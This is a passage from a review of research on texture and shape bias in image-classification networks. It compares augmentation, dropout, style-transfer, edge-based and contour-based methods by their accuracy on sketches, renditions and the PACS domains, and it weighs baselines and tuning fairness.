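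Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that pushing networks away from natural textures improves their performance on renditions. That is plausible for style transfer and DeepAugment, which visibly replace or distort the object's surface. AugMix fits this explanation less well. The paper that introduced it lists "preserving much of the image semantics and local statistics" as an advantage, and local statistics define texture. Yet AugMix does almost as well as style transfer. It may help because posterized images have flat areas of colour, a bit like a cartoon or screen print, or because the consistency loss makes the network generally more stable. Either way, a method can improve accuracy on renditions without making texture useless for classification.

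For DeepAugment, it doesn't seem to matter much which network distorts the images. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered the error on ImageNet-R to 58.5% with the compression network alone and to 60.3% with the sharpening network alone. An untrained network with random weights lowered it to 57.6%, slightly better than the two trained networks together. Using all three lowered it to 56.0%.

The untrained network is a stack of random filters, so it works much like RandConv. But it lowered the error on photographs as well, from 7.9% to 7.2%, while RandConv raised it for ResNet-18, possibly because the untrained network adds limited distortion to the original image instead of replacing it. The classifiers and training set-ups also differ, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason. It does show that random filtering doesn't always harm accuracy on photographs.

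*Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) found that altering textures with a larger pool of styles helped more than restyling the same images repeatedly from a small pool. With only 15 styles, style transfer had little advantage over random changes to colour and contrast. These experiments were on segmentation (labelling every pixel in a scene), so the result may not hold for drawings. If it does, tests that use few styles will understate how much style transfer can help.

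### Keeping texture in the label

The methods so far treat texture as something to ignore. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, argue that a network needs both cues, since it is hard to tell a lemon from an orange by shape alone. They make cue-conflict images from pairs of training photographs, for example a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and give each image a label that is part chimpanzee and part lemon:

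$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.8, the label for this image is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trains on these images and ordinary photographs together, keeping separate internal statistics for each kind. At test time, it uses only the statistics for ordinary photographs.

Changing $\gamma$ gives an unusually good control. With $\gamma = 1$ the label is the shape's class alone, and with $\gamma = 0$ it is the texture's class alone, but the images come from the same procedure. The results for ResNet-50 are as follows (top-1 accuracy):

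| Label on the cue-conflict images | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No such images | 76.4% | 23.8% | 36.2% |
| Texture only | – | 24.3% | 36.7% |
| Shape only | 76.2% | 27.9% | 40.6% |
| 80% shape, 20% texture | 76.9% | 28.4% | 40.8% |

Training with texture labels added only half a point on each set of drawings, while shape labels added more than four. The gain therefore depends on what the network is trained to recognise in the altered images, as well as on seeing them. Training with texture labels is an imperfect control, because learning to name the texture could offset some of the benefit of seeing unfamiliar images. But it is much better than comparing a network trained on altered images with one that never saw any.

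Labels that mixed shape and texture gave almost the same accuracy on drawings as shape labels alone. On photographs, the mixed labels beat ordinary training by half a point. Doubling the length of ordinary training didn't improve accuracy on photographs, so that gain probably doesn't come from extra computation.

The network with mixed labels also kept its ability to recognise textures. Li and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network to recognise materials in photographs. The ordinary network scored 74.6%, the one with shape labels 73.3%, and the one with mixed labels 75.8%. So a network can get better at drawings without getting worse at recognising textures, although the SIN and RandConv results might suggest that the two have to trade off.

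The ordinary ResNet-50 in these experiments had an accuracy of 36.2% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as the 36.1% in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, so it is reasonable to compare the two papers. Training with mixed labels gave 40.8%, slightly worse than style transfer (41.5%) or AugMix (41.1%). Unlike style transfer from paintings, this method never shows the network any art, so familiarity with brushwork can't explain its gain.

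### How much of the gap remains

All of the results above are for convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, can also gain from augmentation. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) estimates which parts of an image a prediction depends on, then uses those estimates to decide how to alter the training images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this raised a standard vision transformer's accuracy from 53.2% to 55.5% on ImageNet-R, from 47.8% to 50.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and from 93.5% to 94.9% on photographs. The method isn't designed to remove texture, so these gains are weak evidence about whether texture-altering methods would help transformers. The scores aren't comparable with those above because this test has far fewer classes.

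Training ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix closes about a fifth of the accuracy gap between photographs and renditions. The network still misclassifies more than half of the renditions, compared with 8% of the photographs. ResNeXt-101, which has over three times as many parameters, does better. The same combination reduced its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 47.9% without reducing its accuracy on photographs. Its error on photographs of the same classes is 6.1%, so it is still almost eight times as likely to misclassify a rendition as a photograph.

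The improvement on sketches is even smaller for ResNet-50. With ordinary training, its accuracy is 52.6 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet photographs. Training with mixed shape and texture labels reduces this gap to 48.5 points. Among the networks trained on all 1,000 classes, the most accurate on sketches is a smaller network, ResNet-18, which reaches 30.7% with RandConv.

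## Do blur, edge maps and line drawings work as well as altered textures?

Random colour changes, blur and noise improve accuracy on sketches about as much as most texture-altering methods do, with little loss of accuracy on photographs. Training on edges also helps, but in a direct comparison it helped less than training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). Researchers have also tried imitating infant vision and starting training with line drawings or silhouettes. These methods raise shape bias, but there is little evidence so far on whether they improve accuracy on drawings made by people.

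### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that part of the texture bias comes from random cropping. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When they used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tested. But ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

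They then went back to random crops and distorted half of the training images. Noise on its own raised the shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Colour distortion here means shifting an image's colours at random and sometimes turning it grey. In the next experiment they added the changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones:

| Change added | Shape bias | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
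| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Distortions applied to 75% of images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

(The shape bias in the blur row may be a copying error, because it and two related figures are identical to those for noise on its own.)

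Colour distortion accounts for 5.7 of the 8.5 points gained on sketches, although it raised the shape bias by only about six points. Since the sketches are black and white, much of that gain may come from the network relying less on colour rather than more on shape.

The last two changes raised the shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2% without improving accuracy on sketches. The bias rose partly because the network gave fewer texture answers and partly because it named the shape's class more often, in 38.3% of all cue-conflict images, up from 29.1%.

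An ordinary network may already contain much of the shape information it needs. Hermann and colleagues froze two networks trained on central crops, then trained a simple classifier on their internal outputs to name the shape in cue-conflict images. The classifier was right for 77.9% of images with AlexNet and 66.2% with ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The networks' own answers matched the shape for fewer than 20% of the images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier was trained on cue-conflict images. Still, it suggests that distortions may work partly by getting a network to use information it would have anyway.

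### Training that imitates infant vision

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to build a training schedule. Each pass through the training images makes the simulated viewer one, two or four months older, depending on the version. At every age, the schedule changes the images in three ways:

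1. It blurs them. For an image $w$ pixels wide and a viewer with visual acuity $x$, the width of the blur is $\sigma = w/(750x)$. In a 224-pixel image, that is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.
2. It removes faint detail. The method breaks the image down into waves of different sizes and deletes those with too little power. In two of the three versions, the cut-off at birth is one ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest wave, and it falls with age.
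3. It fades the colours. If $S_t$ is colour sensitivity at age $t$, from 0 to 1, the network sees $(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$, a blend of the grey and full-colour images.

Lu and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0% on photographs. The mildest version raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and the strongest reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. These figures are medians across the 16 categories, so they aren't directly comparable with Hermann and colleagues' percentages.

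Removing faint detail produces most of the effect. On its own, it gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that weak waves carry mostly texture, while strong ones carry the object's overall structure. Shuffling the ages also gave a lower shape bias than presenting them in sequence.

Lu and colleagues report no sketch or rendition scores, so none of this is evidence about drawings. Their closest test is IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 scenes, each arranged to form a hidden shape such as a cat or a teapot. The strongest version identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on style-transferred images. This suggests it makes more use of overall layout, which might help with drawings. But in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, sketch accuracy stopped improving well before shape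 bias stopped rising, so a shape bias of 90% doesn't guarantee a good sketch score.

### Line drawings or silhouettes first, photographs later

Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, trained networks on line drawings before colour photographs. A separate network made the drawings automatically from photographs in STL-10, a small collection with ten classes. They trained ResNet-18 in four ways:

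| Training | Colour photographs | Line versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| Lines only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Lines, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then lines | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Training on lines first improved accuracy on both kinds of image, compared with training on photographs only. But the test drawings appear to be machine-made, like those used in training. A network trained on such lines should do better on them, so the 13-point gain doesn't show that it would recognise a person's sketch. The network also lost most of what it had learned about lines when it was then trained on photographs, as its accuracy on the line versions fell from 62.6% to less than half that.

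The same paper compares line drawings with altered textures, but only by accuracy on photographs. Pretraining on images in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso also helped, but less than pretraining on line drawings. After pretraining on line drawings, ResNet-18 needed only 70% of the STL-10 training photographs to match ordinary training on all of them. On full ImageNet, with a different network, pretraining on line drawings raised accuracy on photographs only from 67.9% to 68.8%. The 32 extra passes of pretraining could explain such a small gain, unless the ordinary network trained for equally long. Shape bias also rose in the seven cue-conflict categories that STL-10 covers, but the paper shows this only in a plot.

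Silhouettes are even sparser than line drawings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, used them in contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. Contrastive learning pushes the network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The new method also extracts the silhouette of the object in each photograph, sorts the silhouettes into groups of similar shape, and treats the centre of each group as a "shape prototype". It then pulls the output for each photograph towards its prototype by adding this loss:

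$$-\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot s_p/\phi_p)}{\sum_j \exp(v\cdot s_j/\phi_j)}$$

Here $v$ is the network's output for the photograph, $s_p$ is the prototype of the photograph's group, the $s_j$ are all the prototypes being compared, and $\phi_j$ reflects how tightly packed group $j$ is. The loss is small when the output is much closer to $s_p$ than to the other prototypes.

With ResNet-18 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, this beat six standard methods early in training but later fell behind the best of them. After 100 passes, accuracy on photographs was 70.2%, compared with 65.8% for the best standard method. After 400 passes, it was 71.8%, compared with 77.2%. The groups had come to match the classes less closely, which makes sense because different kinds of object can have similar silhouettes. Using prototypes for the first 100 passes and MoCo v2, a standard contrastive method, for the other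 300 gave 78.0%, one point better than using MoCo v2 for all 400.

Training with shape prototypes alone gave a shape bias above 50%, but a different version had the best accuracy on photographs. The paper also reports better average accuracy across 17 sets of unusual images, though an average over so many kinds of image can't show whether the method helps with drawings.

### Edge maps and event cameras

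Training on edge maps doesn't necessarily teach a classifier to recognise shape. When Hermann and colleagues applied an edge filter to half of ResNet-50's training images, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%, almost entirely because it classified fewer images by texture. The share of cue-conflict images it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9%, while the share it classified by shape rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Accuracy on photographs fell by more than five points.

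*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) took its edges from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. Edges show up reliably in its recordings, but texture appears only when there is movement. The recordings came from N-ImageNet, which other researchers made by pointing an event camera at ImageNet photographs on a monitor.

The method is called distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher, a ResNet-34, trained on event recordings. The student, also a ResNet-34, sees only ordinary photographs and minimises

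$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(p_s, y) + \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the student's and teacher's class probabilities, $y$ is the correct label, and $T$ softens the probabilities in the second term so that the teacher's less likely answers count for more. The student therefore learns partly from the label and partly from what the teacher made of the same picture as an event recording. In the main version $\alpha$ is 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$ the student ignores the labels, and its accuracy on photographs drops from 73.9% to 53.5%, because the teacher itself is right only 48.4% of the time.

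The most useful part of the paper is a comparison of several training methods on the same network. In one, the teacher learned from edge maps made by the Canny algorithm, a standard edge detector. In another, the network trained on SIN and ImageNet together:

| ResNet-34 training | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 23.7% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 28.1% |
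| Canny-edge teacher | 71.1% | 27.9% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 25.4% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 72.2% | 30.8% |

The two edge-based methods gained just over four points on sketches, while SIN gained seven and lost less accuracy on photographs. Part of the difference could come from the SIN network's training recipe, which differed from that of the other two.

An event camera doesn't seem necessary for recognising sketches, since Canny edges worked almost as well and reduced accuracy on photographs less. Shape bias was 37.5% for the student with the event teacher and 27.0% for the one with the Canny teacher, compared with 21.2% for ordinary training, but the two students were only 0.2 points apart on sketches.

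Some of the event student's gain probably comes from relying less on colour. When Kihara and colleagues turned ImageNet photographs grey, the ordinary network lost 11.5 points and the event student lost 5.1. The gain shrank when both networks used a longer, more modern training recipe with stronger augmentation. The event student was then only two points better on sketches and about five points worse on photographs.

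### Photographs paired with sketches

*Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) trains a network on Sketchy, a set of 75,471 sketches that people drew of 12,500 photographs in 125 categories. Through contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar outputs for a photograph and a sketch of the same object, and different outputs for different objects. Fur and colour are little help in matching a photograph to a pencil sketch, so this training strongly favours the use of shape. The aim is to find matching points in the two pictures, such as the same spot on an airplane's wing, rather than to name the object.

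This network was trained on tens of thousands of sketches, so a good score on a sketch test could come from using shape better or from having trained on pencil lines. PACS would be a particularly poor test, because some of its sketches come from Sketchy and the network may have trained on the same drawings. A cue-conflict test has less of this problem because its images contain no sketches, but it measures shape bias rather than accuracy on drawings.

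### Accuracy on sketches and the cost on photographs

ImageNet-Sketch is the main test used for both these methods and texture replacement. For ResNet-50, the closest comparison is training on mixed shape and texture labels, which raised accuracy by 4.6 points on sketches and 0.5 on photographs. Colour distortion alone raised it by 5.7 and 0.3 points. Adding blur and noise brought the gain on sketches to 7.4 points, with a loss of 0.7 on photographs. Training ResNet-34 on both Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet gave a similar result, a gain of 7.1 points on sketches and a loss of 1.7 on photographs.

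RandConv gained more on sketches with ResNet-18 (8.6 to 10.5 points), but it also lost more accuracy on photographs. Except within Kihara and colleagues' table, these comparisons involve different networks or training recipes, so a difference of a point or two doesn't mean much.

Colour distortion therefore rivals texture replacement on sketches and is much simpler. It may do less well on paintings, where training on varied textures could prepare a network for brushwork in a way that changing colours does not.

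## Do the gains carry over to the art, cartoon and sketch domains of PACS?

Methods that discourage a network from relying on texture improve accuracy on PACS, mostly on sketches. They help less with cartoons and barely help with paintings when the network has trained only on photographs. The size of the gains depends heavily on the training domains and on how well the researchers trained the baseline network.

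### Single-source and leave-one-out training

PACS experiments usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Researchers then train it further on three of the four domains (the leave-one-out protocol) or on only one (the single-source protocol), and test it on the rest.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, used both protocols, and their results show how much the choice matters. Their ordinary ResNet-18 had the following accuracy on sketches:

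| Training domain | Accuracy on sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Photographs | 33.6% |
| Paintings | 56.4% |
| Cartoons | 64.9% |
| All three | 70.2% |

Training on cartoons instead of photographs almost doubled the network's accuracy, with no attempt to change its shape bias. (The 33.6% may be a misprint. The paper gives the gain from its own method here as 14.8 points in one table and 6.1 in another, so the ordinary network may have scored 42.3%. That is still far below the other figures.)

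A method that improves leave-one-out accuracy on sketches may just be making better use of the cartoons in the training set. Training on photographs alone rules this out, so it better tests whether relying more on shape in photographs helps with drawings.

### How Informative Dropout works

Informative Dropout uses the fact that texture is repetitive. A patch of fur looks much like the fur around it, whereas the corner of an eye stands out from its surroundings. The method measures how much each patch differs from its neighbours, and during training it switches off parts of the network's response to the patches that differ least.

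For each patch $p$, it looks at the 49 patches in a 7-by-7 neighbourhood $N(p)$, which includes $p$ itself, and calculates

$$I(p) = -\log \sum_{p' \in N(p)} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-p'\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) + \text{constant}$$

A nearly identical neighbour adds about 1 to the sum, and a very different one adds about 0. The number $h$ sets how close two patches must be to count as similar. The self-information $I(p)$ is low for a patch of even fur and high for the corner of an eye. The method then sets some of the layer's outputs to zero, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{-I(p)/T}$.

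Suppose all 49 patches around a piece of fur are nearly identical, giving a sum of about 49, while the corner of the eye matches only itself, giving a sum of about 1. With $T = 1$, each draw is about 49 times as likely to pick the fur as the eye. Lowering $T$ increases this ratio, and raising it brings the method closer to ordinary dropout, which switches off outputs regardless of what the patch contains.

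Shi and colleagues apply this dropout only to the early layers. They then remove it and train a little longer on unaltered images, so the final network has the same design as an ordinary ResNet.

One test of whether the network had come to rely on overall structure was to cut images into a grid and shuffle the pieces, which destroys the layout but keeps the texture within each piece. With 16 pieces, an ordinary network scored 93.0%, while one trained with Informative Dropout scored 79.9%. This suggests that the second network depends more on how the parts fit together, although the test doesn't measure shape bias on cue-conflict images.

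It is less certain that the method mainly removes texture. For training on photographs, the paper reports $T = 0.03$, near the bottom of the range it searched (0.01 to 1). Shi and colleagues explain that a low $T$ drops only the least informative patches, such as areas of solid colour, and preserves most of the texture. So some of the benefit may come from relying less on plain backgrounds and smooth surfaces, rather than on textures such as fur or brickwork.

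The paper that introduced PAR, the penalty on small patches, also reports results for "InfoDrop", an earlier method by Achille and Soatto. That method did worse on average than ordinary training on recoloured and filtered versions of small photographs. This isn't evidence about Informative Dropout, which is a different method.

### Results after training on photographs alone

Shi and colleagues compared Informative Dropout with pretraining on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). All the networks were ResNet-50s that trained on PACS photographs and no other PACS domain. The figures in brackets are differences from the ordinary network:

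| Method | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet pretraining | 73.68% | 34.34% | 36.73% |
| ImageNet and SIN pretraining | 72.80% (−0.88) | 40.04% (+5.70) | 58.70% (+21.97) |
| The same, then ImageNet alone | 74.51% (+0.83) | 38.38% (+4.04) | 42.61% (+5.88) |
| Informative Dropout | 74.07% (+0.39) | 41.40% (+7.06) | 54.31% (+17.58) |

The gains on sketches are much larger than any on ImageNet-Sketch, though PACS is a much easier test. The gains on cartoons are moderate, and even the best network misclassifies almost 60% of them. On paintings, no method changes the score by even one point.

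The result for paintings is surprising, because brushwork should mislead a network that relies on texture. The ordinary network misclassified about a quarter of the paintings, so there was room for improvement. Perhaps the paintings it gets wrong are hard for other reasons, such as unusual composition or distorted figures. SIN's textures all come from paintings, so its result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing many painted textures prepares a network for art.

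Further training on ordinary ImageNet cuts SIN's gain on sketches from 22.0 points to 5.9, but its gain on cartoons only from 5.7 to 4.0. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, this extra step gave the best accuracy on photographs and the best object detection, so the version of SIN training that works best on photographs keeps little of the benefit for sketches. Shi and colleagues note that some SIN images may already look like sketches, which is another reason for caution about the 22-point gain.

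Informative Dropout doesn't have that problem, because it adds no new images. But its 17.6-point gain has other weaknesses. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. The only random changes to the training images were cropping and mirroring, without the colour changes that are an easy way to improve accuracy on sketches.

Another concern is how Shi and colleagues chose their settings. When they varied $T$ to make the network rely more on overall structure, accuracy on all three unseen domains rose and then fell, and each domain had a different best setting. They say they used validation accuracy to choose, but accuracy on photographs can't identify the best setting for sketches. Even an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on PACS photographs classifies 99.9% of them correctly, so almost any reasonable setting will look equally good.

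### Leave-one-out results

The pattern is similar when the network trains on three domains, except that paintings benefit too. Wang and colleagues tested PAR with AlexNet, and Shi and colleagues tested Informative Dropout with ResNet-18:

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 63.3% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet, PAR | 66.9% | 67.1% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 77.9% | 74.9% | 70.2% |
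| ResNet-18, Informative Dropout | 80.3% | 76.5% | 76.4% |

PAR gained 8.6 points on the PACS sketches, compared with about one on ImageNet-Sketch. The version of PAR that penalises the second layer instead of the first scored higher still on the PACS sketches, at 64.1%, although it had the lowest score of the PAR variants on ImageNet-Sketch. Results on one set of sketches therefore don't necessarily predict results on the other.

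Xu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Shape Guided Gradient Voting for Domain Generalization*, added shape information more directly, by using a separate network to turn each training image into a line sketch. They then trained AlexNet on the originals and the sketches together. Accuracy on PACS sketches rose from 59.1% to 68.5%, but it rose by only one point on cartoons and 0.2 on paintings. If the network had learned to use shape in general, its accuracy on cartoons and paintings should have risen more. It probably mainly became familiar with lines on a plain background.

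In the same experiment, random colour changes, by contrast, added 7.0 points on sketches and 4.6 on paintings, but nothing on cartoons. Using both kinds of extra image raised accuracy on sketches to 72.2%.

The full method adds a voting rule. Three versions of the images (original, line sketch and recoloured) from each of three domains give nine proposed changes to each of the network's weights. The method changes a weight only if at least six of the nine go in the same direction, and then it uses only those. Compared with using all nine, this raised the score by 4.7 points on paintings and 2.1 on cartoons but lowered it by 1.7 on sketches.

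### Borrowing styles from the other training domains

Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, used style transfer during training on PACS itself. Each time a training image is used, it has a 10% chance of being replaced by a restyled copy. One version takes the styles from a collection of paintings. Another takes them from the other training domains, so a photograph of a horse might take on the colours and texture of a cartoon.

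The two versions did about equally well. With ResNet-18, borrowing styles from the other domains gave 83.2% on paintings, 78.9% on cartoons and 79.9% on sketches, while using the painting collection gave 84.6%, 78.8% and 78.9%. These are averages of three runs, and individual sketch runs typically differed from their average by less than one point. A large outside collection of styles therefore isn't necessary when the training domains already look different from each other.

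Somavarapu and colleagues also measured shape bias, which makes theirs one of the more useful PACS experiments for this question. They built cue-conflict images by giving PACS sketches the textures of other classes, using only sketches and textures that all the networks under comparison classified correctly. They also trained a simple classifier on each network's internal outputs to see how often it could name the shape:

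| ResNet-18 training | Shape bias | Shape recovered from internal outputs | Accuracy on PACS sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 5.2% | 47.0% | 65.7% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 8.6% | 52.7% | 71.9% |
| The same, with restyled images | 29.1% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

All three measures rise together, as the shape explanation predicts. But the simple augmentations account for almost half of the 13-point gain on sketches, although they raised shape bias by only about three points. Even the network with restyled images mostly chose texture over shape when the two conflicted, yet it recognised almost four in five sketches. (Somavarapu and colleagues calculate shape bias separately for each class the network predicts and then average over classes, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.)

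Networks trained with restyling still retained information about texture. A simple classifier could identify the texture 99.1% of the time, compared with 100% for the network trained without augmentation. Restyling seems to have changed how the network used texture more than what it detected.

The choice of style also mattered, and the most useful styles came from the training domain that looks most like the test domain. In tests on sketches, cartoon styles alone gave 79.6%, compared with 74.5% for painting styles and 74.0% for photograph styles. In tests on paintings, photograph styles alone gave 83.3%, compared with 78.2% for cartoon styles. Cartoons share flat areas and bold lines with sketches, and photographs share rich colour and shading with paintings. This suggests that restyling does more than make texture useless, since otherwise the source of the styles should matter much less.

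This may also explain why paintings benefit in leave-one-out training but not in photo-only training. In leave-one-out training, restyling can give the cartoons and sketches the colours of photographs, which makes them look more like paintings. Photo-only training has no cartoons or sketches to restyle.

Too much restyling lowers accuracy. When every training image was restyled, rather than 10% of them, accuracy fell to 75.4% on sketches and 72.1% on cartoons. The drop was larger on cartoons, at almost seven points.

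### Changing style inside the network

Style-Agnostic Networks (SagNets) change style in the network's internal representation of an image instead of in its pixels. *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines style as the average and spread of each filter's output across the image, and content as the remaining pattern of where each filter responds strongly or weakly.

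During training, a SagNet takes the outputs $z$ and $z'$ for two images and gives the first a mixture of both styles:

$$\mathrm{SR}(z,z') = \hat{\sigma}\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \hat{\mu}$$

$\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the average and standard deviation of each filter's output for the first image, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are random blends of the two images' values. The fraction removes the first image's style, and the rest of the formula applies the blend. The network must predict the first image's class from the result, so it can't depend on a particular style.

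A second classifier gets the opposite combination, the first image's style with the second image's content, and is trained to predict the first image's class from the style. Training also adjusts the early layers so that this classifier gives every class the same probability. PAR uses a side classifier in much the same way, but applies it to small patches instead of overall style.

Nam and colleagues tested SagNets based on ResNet-18 on the cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues. The SagNets classified more images by shape and fewer by texture than an ordinary network did, and their shape bias increased as the second part of the training got more weight. Nam and colleagues add that increasing this weight doesn't always improve final accuracy, because it makes the network harder to train.

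They also found that as shape bias rose, it became harder to tell from a network's internal outputs whether an image was a photograph or a cue-conflict image. They conclude that networks with a higher shape bias generalise better across domains. The measurement is not enough to show this, because a network that produced the same output for every image would also make the two kinds impossible to tell apart, but it would be useless as a classifier.

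### Classifying from contours alone

*Shape-Biased Domain Generalization via Shock Graph Embeddings* (Narayanan, Rajendran and Kimia, 2021) took the idea furthest by discarding the image and keeping only its contours. The method detects edges, joins them into contours and converts these into a shock graph. If every contour were set on fire at the same moment and the flames spread at equal speed, the places where flames from different contours met would form a skeleton. An elephant's skeleton would include branches for the trunk and legs. A graph neural network, which takes points and connections as input instead of pixels, then learns to name the object from the skeleton.

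The paper reports that this beats ordinary training with ResNet-50 by 32% on PACS. That is a relative improvement, from an average accuracy of 35.8% to 47.5%, or 11.7 percentage points. The comparison also uses networks that started from random weights instead of ImageNet pretraining. Narayanan and colleagues argue that this is fairer, because their own network had no pretraining, and they acknowledge that the other methods would do better with it. But it means that all the scores are low for PACS:

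| Method, leave-one-out | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shock graphs | 53.2% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 54.2% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, no pretraining | 50.8% | 29.1% | 39.2% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-18, self-challenging, no pretraining | 55.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% | 37.2% | 47.0% |

Self-challenging is a training method that hides the features a network currently relies on most, so it learns to use others. Its average accuracy is within half a point of that of shock graphs, and it beats them on every domain except sketches. Some of the ordinary networks also look badly trained. ResNet-18 averaged 15.5%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing, and AlexNet scored only 8.9% on sketches. The plain AlexNet that Li and colleagues used when they introduced PACS was pretrained on ImageNet, and it matched the shock graphs' score on sketches.

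The graph network's 17-point advantage over self-challenging on sketches is still notable, particularly since it has only 257,000 parameters, compared with about 11 million for ResNet-18. Contours alone are enough to recognise many sketches of these seven classes. They work much less well for paintings, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is because painted texture produces contours inside the object. If so, shape is harder to separate from texture in a painting than in a photograph or sketch, which may be another reason why shape-based methods help little with paintings.

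### Do the gains survive equal tuning?

The most serious objection to results on PACS is that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ordinary network they compare it with. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced the DomainBed test suite to measure how much this affects results. DomainBed compares fourteen algorithms, with ordinary training among them, on seven image datasets, including PACS.

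For every algorithm and test domain, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings and selects the best by a fixed rule, then repeats the process three times. This required training 58,000 networks. For PACS and the other collections of real images, the networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, all trained with random crops, mirror images, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale.

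Under these conditions, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven collections, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. On PACS, ordinary training reached 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches. Somavarapu and colleagues got about the same sketch score with restyled images and the smaller ResNet-18, so a larger network with careful tuning can do as well as a smaller one with a special method.

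The rule for choosing the final network can also create apparent gains. Choosing settings by accuracy on the test domain, which a fair test doesn't allow, raised the average accuracy of ordinary training in DomainBed by 2.3 points. When Somavarapu and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached during training, as had been done for one competing method, their score on sketches rose from 79.9% to 81.5%.

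SagNet is the only one of the fourteen algorithms designed to reduce reliance on style or texture, and its average gain, like the others', was at most one point. DomainBed didn't include PAR, Informative Dropout or restyling between domains. The average also covers collections made up entirely of photographs and two of handwritten digits, so a method could help noticeably with PACS sketches and still gain little overall. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence against large general improvements from these methods, but weaker evidence about sketches.

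Differences between baselines are large enough to account for much of the gains that the leave-one-out papers report. Wang and colleagues compared PAR with an ordinary AlexNet that scored 54.0% on sketches, a figure they took from Li and colleagues. Xu, Wang and Chen's ordinary AlexNet scored 59.1%. PAR's gain over that network would be 3.5 points instead of 8.6, although the two papers may have trained their networks differently.

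DomainBed doesn't test training on photographs alone, where the gains on sketches are largest. Shi and colleagues trained their ordinary network without colour changes. In the leave-one-out experiments, augmentation that included colour changes added six or seven points on sketches. If it added as much after photo-only training, Informative Dropout would still be about ten points ahead. But colour changes might help more when the network has seen only photographs, so the real advantage could be smaller.

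## Is shape bias itself the cause of the gains?

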